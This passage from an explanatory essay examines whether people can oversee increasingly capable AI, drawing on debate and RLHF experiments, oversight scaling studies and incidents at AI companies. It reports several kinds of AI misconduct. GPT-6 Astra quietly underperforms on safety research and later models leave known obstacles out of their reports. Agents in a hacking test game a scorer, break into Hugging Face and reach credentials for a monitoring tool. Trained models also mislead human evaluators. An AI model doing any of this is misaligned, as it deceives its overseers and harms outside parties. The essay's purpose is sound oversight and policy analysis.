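But the experiment by Khan and colleagues included an easy, reliable check. Software marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, and the judges knew to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was also that they had read the story. An overseer of very capable AI may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

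A larger trial from October 2026 had no quotation tool and produced a much smaller benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on little-known scientific and technical subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

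Guessing between two options would be right half the time. The debate group started below that, so some of its gain may have come from people who guessed both times. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 people, too few for a score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. A larger pool that also included people who read a debate before discussing it with others got 61.3% right, which is harder to attribute to luck. Debate probably helped, but these judges were still wrong about two times in five.

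Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 did better than the rest. Three quarters of them were right, but they made up only 28% of the pool. A company could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to experts. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

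Replacing the human judges with AI gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When several copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. These results count against plans to have weaker AI judge stronger AI without people. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts already.

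People rarely see a debate in everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a user typically reviews one model's answer, and that many mistakes by people with a single adviser happen because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence. An AI critic gives users some of the benefit of an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites studies in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but also made up problems.

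### What training on human approval does

The judges' verdicts in these experiments had no effect on the AI, but in real development companies train models to produce answers that people rate highly. If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards the wrong answer as much as the right one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on a reward that imitated human judgement, then had people evaluate answers from before and after the training. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% for questions about long passages and from 30% to 48% for computer programs.

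This makes people's approval weaker evidence that a program is correct. If half of all programs are wrong and people approve 90% of the correct ones, about a quarter of the approved programs would be wrong before training and more than a third after it.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Although nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that people thought of. On the reading questions, it was also better at making up evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently.

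Mitchell and colleagues warned that overseers' approvals could teach agents to look convincing, and this experiment shows that something similar can happen. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. A company can therefore avoid much of the problem if it can get reliable answers for its training tasks, which is again more likely when the work is easy to check.

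The experiment can't show how much of the evaluators' failure to catch errors came from lack of understanding and how much from lack of time. They had three minutes for each question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes for each program. They might have caught most of the errors if they'd had an hour. The models were also tiny by today's standards, and only ten people, all students, judged the programs.

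### A widening gap in ability

The case for pacing depends partly on whether oversight gets harder as AI improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one AI model tries to get past another. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two players' ratings in a game differ by some gap, the weaker player should win with probability

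P(weaker player wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

An overseer rated 400 Elo points below its opponent would be expected to win one game in 11. General ability helps more in some games than in others, so Engels and colleagues estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability. They also let the overseer use a chain of helpers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the model that needs overseeing. Every link has to work, so a chain of four links that each work 90% of the time would work only 66% of the time.

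These are the estimated chances of success for an overseer 400 points below the AI it oversees, using the best number of links:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side of a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

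A judge who flipped a coin would be right in 50% of debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's figure is by far the highest, but it can't be compared directly with the others. At this gap, then, none of the four methods worked well, and all did worse at larger gaps.

The results are somewhat encouraging for scalable oversight. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better at evading oversight, so upgrading the overseer would help a lot. The results were less favourable in Backdoor Code, where more capable models succeeded more often as attackers. They were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though no better at hiding one.

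AI models played every role in these games, so the percentages don't apply directly to people. A company can replace an AI overseer with a better one each time its models improve, but people improve far more slowly, and without AI help they fall further behind with each new model. The games were also simple, and the models were instructed to deceive. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

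### AI that does safety research

Safety research is hard to oversee because there is often no known answer to check the results against. When an experiment fails, the idea may have been bad, the task may have been too difficult, or the AI that ran it may have done poor work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing poor work on some safety research without disclosing it.

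Researchers first noticed in August that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes how a project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to a different model.

OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The two versions differed only in the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both.

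According to the OpenAI report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's monitors did not flag as misaligned most of the sessions in which researchers had noticed the model underperforming. In most of those sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

A supervisor would have had trouble seeing the difference too. If the graded items were independent, the supervisor would need nearly 500 in each version to have a good chance of telling 10% from 16%. Someone running a single project sees only one version and would probably conclude that the problem was hard.

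The evidence points more to excessive caution than to a plot. Excluding open refusals reduced the gap only from six percentage points to five, but excluding every run whose written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75 points. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities, though it can't rule out motives that don't appear in the reasoning.

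Training may have widened the gap. It grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its work. In one test, an automated grader gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for refusing openly or doing the whole task. OpenAI hasn't shown that this grader caused the problem. But it is the same kind of failure that Wen and colleagues found with human judgement, in which training rewards bad work that the grader doesn't recognise as bad.

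OpenAI's newer models don't seem to have made supervision easier. In its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A supervisor who relies on the models' reports may never learn which problems to look into.

The episode supports pacing, because it shows that companies can't yet count on AI to speed up safety research as much as other research. It weakens the case for scalable oversight, at least for monitors like these. It also lends some support to the design view, because a better grader might have discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's staff found the problem without understanding every piece of research better than the model did. They compared one model with another, and they compared results on the same work described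 in two ways. Overseers could use such comparisons much more widely, but they would still need a way to score the results, and there isn't one for the most original research.

### A trial that could decide

None of these experiments separates a lack of understanding from a lack of time, or shows how human judges fare as models get stronger. A better experiment would give professionals real work by AI agents, including safety experiments, in which experts had planted flaws. The professionals would accept or reject each piece, some within an hour and others with as long as they wanted. Some would work alone, some with a single AI adviser and some with a debate. Three generations of models would produce the work and argue for it, and they would be trying to get flawed work accepted.

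If extra time alone brought people close to the experts' level, the main limit would be hours and staffing, which companies can fix. If debate kept the share of accepted flaws low across generations, scalable oversight would have its best evidence so far. If that share rose with each generation whatever help people had, the case for pacing would be much stronger. The trial should also record how long good judgements take. If they took weeks even with AI help, human judgement would slow down any company that kept relying on it, as the fourth view expects.

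Carro and colleagues' groups of 80 to 92 people were too small to reliably detect a difference between 48% and 58%, which takes about 390 judgements in each group. Testing every combination of two time limits, three kinds of help and three generations of models would take about 7,000 judgements. If each judgement took two hours on average, at $100 an hour, the judges would cost $1.4 million, roughly what 60 of OpenAI's heaviest AI users together spend on AI in a day. Even this trial could cover only flaws that some expert already understands. Overseers would have to hope that the results carry over to work that no human expert can assess.

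## Whether AI companies act on warnings in time

An overseer who correctly judges that an AI system is misbehaving still needs somebody to stop it. In a company, a warning usually passes through five steps. A person or a monitor detects a sign of trouble, someone reports it to the people responsible, they interpret it, a person with authority decides what to do, and staff act on the decision. The delays add up:

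time to action = detection + reporting + interpretation + decision + action

Suppose an agent starts misusing an internal system and will cause serious harm after 48 hours. The table shows an invented company's response times in hours, first under its current procedures, then with instant detection, and then with a rule that on-call engineers must pause the agent unless they can show within half an hour that the alarm is false.

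| Step | Now | Instant detection | Pause by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Report | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interpret | 24 | 24 | 0.5 |
| Decide | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Act | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 72 | 60 | 18.5 |

Even with instant detection, the company responds 12 hours too late. If the new detector also raises more alerts and interpretation takes 48 hours as a result, the response slows to 84 hours in total. The pause rule doesn't speed up detection, but it stops the agent with more than a day to spare.

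Even a fast process fails if someone at any step wrongly dismisses the warning. If each of the five steps passes on 90% of the real warnings it receives, only 59% of real warnings lead to action.

### Two theories of dangerous organisations

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether organisations can handle such warnings reliably. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their staff are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Operators thought the reactor had too much cooling water and cut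 the supply, which made the accident much worse.

Perrow thought extra safety devices could backfire, because they add parts that may fail or mislead people. He also thought the people closest to a fault in a complex system need the freedom to investigate it, while a tightly coupled system needs a fast, coordinated response from the centre. He didn't think an organisation could do both well, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power.

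Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful after studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded deck. Even the most junior sailor must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor for a false alarm, and officers often publicly congratulate one who was right. The crew therefore follows a strict hierarchy in ordinary business but lets the sailor on the spot decide in an emergency, the combination that Perrow considered unworkable. In terms of the five steps, one sailor detects, interprets and decides within seconds.

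Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since an accident confirms it and a long run without one may only mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not show that others would get the same results by copying them. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. His findings fit Perrow's theory better, because there had been a series of near-accidents and people often cared more about avoiding blame than about learning from them.

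Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people can get used to a warning sign. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable, and the next safe landing seemed to prove them right. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, the company's managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next day. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules and not knowingly gambled with lives.

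The shuttle's 24 earlier safe landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that all 24 would land safely.

AI companies easily meet Perrow's condition of complexity. Thousands of agents share computer systems, and staff can't predict everything a new model will try. Their systems are less tightly coupled than a nuclear plant's, because a company can stop an internal test at almost any time without physical danger. That should give staff time to think, as long as the agents stay inside the company's own systems.

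The companies have more trouble meeting the conditions for high reliability. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same operations thousands of times, while AI developers have to learn the habits of a new model every few months. Their staff also disagree about how seriously the companies take safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement printed in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that new rules and laws won't fix this unless the culture changes too. Thezvi thinks Anthropic works hard at its safety culture, which is better than its rivals' but still not good enough.

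### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of how a frontier developer handles warnings. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had received impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

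METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The account of who noticed what comes from OpenAI's own technical report. The company says it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not lead OpenAI to shut the board down |
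| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal system | They took the system offline that day, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had reported a break-in | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
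| 19–20 July | The security tool raised another alert | Staff stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and told the company |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face had shut them out before the alert on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment OpenAI discovered its role, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

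The main problem was that the warning reached people who could investigate it but not those who could combine it with other warnings. People had seen the message board more than six weeks before the attack, and responders identified it again two weeks before. But in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

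The responders in June also had the right facts and drew the wrong conclusion from them. Vaughan's work suggests one reason. When agents are being tested on hacking, suspicious network activity has an innocent explanation, as the damaged seals did. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says new kinds of agent behaviour don't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, so recognising them can take several specialist teams.

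The response on 5 July was quick but too narrow. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. Some of the agents had trained while the earlier board was available, and on 8 July agents set up a new one. Fixing the known weaknesses would have shut out a conventional intruder, but these models had apparently learned to look for others.

The main problem was therefore a lack of knowledge. Unclear authority may have been a smaller problem, since OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The quick restart could reflect a reluctance to delay research, but people who sincerely believed they had solved the problem would also have restarted quickly.

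OpenAI didn't need to read all of the agents' messages to stop the test in June, so slow human reading mattered less than it would have if the company had relied on catching the agents in the act. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable.

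OpenAI's responders investigated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which all came on a Saturday or Sunday, so weekends don't explain the failure either. The attack also began on a Saturday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Pausing by default

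OpenAI has changed how it detects problems and how it decides what to do about them. It used to monitor models' written reasoning mainly during internal coding work, and it now also does so during training and testing. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But a day's notice might not have helped under the procedures in place in June, since even two weeks' notice had not.

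OpenAI's new rules for decisions could therefore matter more. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages people at any hour, and they can end the experiment themselves. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

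This rule reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced when managers in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe. It also brings OpenAI closer to the practice on an aircraft carrier, where the person who sees the danger can stop the work. The rule's main weakness is that it depends on what staff classify as "severe", and they will be tempted to classify fewer alerts that way if false alarms keep interrupting expensive experiments. OpenAI could watch for this by having outsiders review a sample of the alerts that staff downgraded.

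Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A capable agent may find and interfere with a monitor, as it may with any other component. For this reason, OpenAI recommends several independent safeguards, which should help if they really are independent. Under Perrow's theory, however, each added safeguard also makes the whole system harder to understand.

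The investigation also found warning signs in training. Axios reports that agents sometimes received rewards after getting round a broken tool in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. One copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate. An automated scorer records this as success, so worrying behavior can look like progress until somebody examines how the agent got its result.

Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. According to Axios, both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* prints a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. A badly configured test may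 well have been the immediate cause, but it doesn't explain why the models went outside the test's limits. An organisation that finds a separate cause for every incident can miss what the incidents have in common.

### A warning line that Anthropic drew for itself

Anthropic decided in advance what would count as a warning, which should make warnings easier to interpret. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development by the time it is making two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, the company said its models had not reached that threshold, but in its November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed it.

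METR published that review 113 days after 15 July, so outsiders waited that long for a second opinion. If capabilities were advancing at twice their earlier speed, Anthropic made more progress in that time than it would have made in seven months at the old rate.

Anthropic was paying attention, since it was measuring its own acceleration and had invited METR to check the result. Co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company began arranging the work earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR had earlier judged, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models.

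Anthropic mainly lacked knowledge, because nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish the speed-up of 1.97 that METR calculated from 2. If a company waits for its best estimate to reach 2, even an unbiased estimate has about an even chance of still being below 2 when the company actually crosses that line. A more cautious company would act once the top of the plausible range reached 2. METR's range for October ran from 1.3 to 3, which would already have met that condition.

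A company's willingness to act is harder to judge. The company that makes the estimate also has to pay for the precautions, so it has a reason to read a close result as below the threshold. According to Calvin, Anthropic also dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks from the third version of its safety policy. If so, crossing the threshold triggers preparations but leaves open whether the company will slow down or stop. After METR's findings, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Later in November the company also delayed training its next model, though this came several months after the models that prompted the question.

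METR's October review raised doubts about whether Anthropic would detect warning signs in the first place. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't sure its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

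A calculation shows why this criticism is serious. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a set of tests clears 95% of safe models but also 80% of misaligned ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to about 9%. Managers who are willing to act on a bad result might therefore never see one. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities also weakens as those abilities grow.

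The shortage was again of knowledge, this time about what the models would do in untested situations. The review was itself limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, in what they describe as a relatively lightweight effort. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, which is evidence that the company was willing to allow an unwelcome assessment to be published.

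### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Warnings depend on people who think it is safe to pass them on. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had made public. They also said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith.

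The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had done wrong. He had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes he was fired for this, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. The researchers say in their letter, described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

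The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also said the case involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The dispute is over whether the researchers broke the rules, how serious any breach was, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed people who had said the same things without criticising the company.

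If the researchers are right, OpenAI lacked the willingness to act on warnings, because it dismissed people for delivering them. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals enforced the confidentiality that companies need before they can show outsiders anything sensitive, and they aren't evidence of any of the four kinds of shortage. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, could ask an independent reviewer to read the investigation file and report a conclusion without publishing any secrets.

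The effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. An employee who can't tell which conversations with METR led to a colleague losing their job has good reason to talk to METR less. On an aircraft carrier, sailors know in advance that they won't suffer for a mistaken warning. OpenAI's promise to forgive honest mistakes is similar, but it will reassure people only if they know what it covers.

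Outside investigators also have reasons to hold back. METR stands by the findings of its report on the attack, but acknowledges that while editing it, it kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. OpenAI says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors and is finalising contracts with them. Those contracts could help a good deal if they let any employee speak to an assessor in private and state what the employee may share.

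## Whether governments can keep pace

An AI company can choose which outside assessors to let in and can later withdraw their access. A government can make access compulsory, but it usually has to pass a law first, and the technology may have changed by the time the law applies. Law changes more slowly than the technology it governs, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Amodei's "pacing" would ease this problem by slowing the technology.

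Faster lawmaking runs into a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer while it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, so acting sooner would not have led the commission to address the more serious harms that emerged later.

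The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge (quoted on the blog barnoldlaw, 2026). Officials who wait may expose citizens to harm, but those who act without technical understanding may write bad rules (Government Transformation, *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*).

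### Amodei on slow politics

In a June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei argues that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He accepts that governments often have good reasons to be slow, because they have grave powers.

The essay also shows Amodei facing Collingridge's dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, he expected serious dangers but thought detailed rules would probably miss them. He had learned this from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, the ones that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Laws are harder to rewrite than a company's policy, so Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and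 Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

By June 2026, Amodei thought that the evidence had arrived, above all in the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, and that governments' first steps were at least a year behind. He wants an agency modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

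Aviation is an awkward model for AI regulation because certification is slow. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, which then flies for decades, whereas frontier developers release new models every few months. Amodei himself complains that drug regulators take seven or eight years to approve a medicine, and he fears that AI-designed drugs will overwhelm them. An AI agency would have to test models in weeks, and it too could be overwhelmed by the number of new releases.

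### Counting in doublings

The gap between lawmaking and AI is easier to picture as the number of times the time horizon doubles while a law is on its way:

doublings = months taken / doubling time in months

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, on 1 August 2024 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The table uses METR's current doubling time and the seven-month doubling time it reported in 2025.

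| | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 40 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| Guterres's deadline | 12 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| The 2026 law postponing parts of the AI Act | 8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Eleven doublings would multiply today's 27-hour time horizon by more than 2,000, to tasks that would take a person about 30 working years. The trend is not a reliable guide that far ahead. But even over Guterres's year, it would increase the horizon tenfold, to tasks of nearly seven working weeks.

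A law doesn't have to change each time AI improves, so counting doublings overstates the problem. A duty to let outsiders test a model makes as much sense for a model that can do 27-hour tasks as for one that can do one-hour tasks. Laws are more likely to need changing when the technology changes in kind. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. They also let the Commission update some technical thresholds without a new law.

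The last row shows that the EU can move faster. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, after EU leaders had asked for simpler rules, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties it postponed would have begun. The same institutions worked five times as fast when they agreed on what they wanted and had a deadline, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because postponing duties takes less drafting than creating them.

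### What Article 14 asks of people

Among the postponed rules is the AI Act's main provision on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. The company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to the job must be able to:

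- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

Few laws treat the psychology of oversight this seriously. But people can know about automation bias and still be affected by it. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox adds that a law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should.

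It is also unclear what would count as compliance. Suppose a bank buys a system for assessing borrowers that comes with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias, an override and a stop button, and its staff take a short course. On paper, the system provides for all five abilities. Someone then plants 100 errors in its output, and the staff catch 39. A regulator could say that this isn't effective oversight. The builder could reply that Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and that the bank's staff were careless. Because the bank's duty to assign competent people is in a separate article, each company can blame the other.

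Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), a company that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply, and the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish them. Much therefore depends on whether the committee requires documents or results. A required test with planted errors would supply the kind of experimental evidence Green wants, which a manual and a training course alone would not.

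The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of another product, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Commission had wanted the rules to start only once standards were ready. Parliament and the national governments insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates prevent a slow committee from delaying the law indefinitely, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without an agreed way to show that they do.

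Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks let fewer errors through. If each person wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and they judge independently, both accept 9% of them. That rises to 24% if the second person sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it 80% of the time. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police use of live facial recognition, as in Green's London example, could therefore be exempt.

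None of this applies to the agents that write code inside AI companies, which aren't normally high-risk systems under the Act. Frontier developers must follow separate rules for general-purpose models, which a small office in Brussels enforces.

### Thirty-eight people in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, inspect its source code, and order a company to withdraw the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would exceed €9 billion.

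Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office has 145 staff. Its AI safety team has 38 people and its compliance team 34. The Commission has proposed another 38 for the new enforcement work, if the 2027 budget allows. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

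Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but doesn't regulate companies. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which may be a newer name. The US center gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. That is roughly $27,000 a day, while each of OpenAI's heaviest users uses at least $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices.

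These bodies look tiny beside the companies, but a regulator doesn't have to match a company's workforce. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough unit of work: two and a half people for 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Suppose the AI Office wanted an assessment of that size for each of the four dangers on Amodei's list, at each of five developers, every time the time horizon doubled:

assessments a year = 4 × 5 × 12/3.6 ≈ 67

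staff needed = 67 × 27.5 / 44 working weeks ≈ 42

The safety team has 38 people, who also write guidance and attend meetings. That is too few, but doubling or tripling the team might be enough. Expanding the team is a far easier problem than reading what the agents write. The estimate assumes that officials would be as skilled as METR's staff and get as much cooperation. METR also left some questions open, and tests may take longer as models improve.

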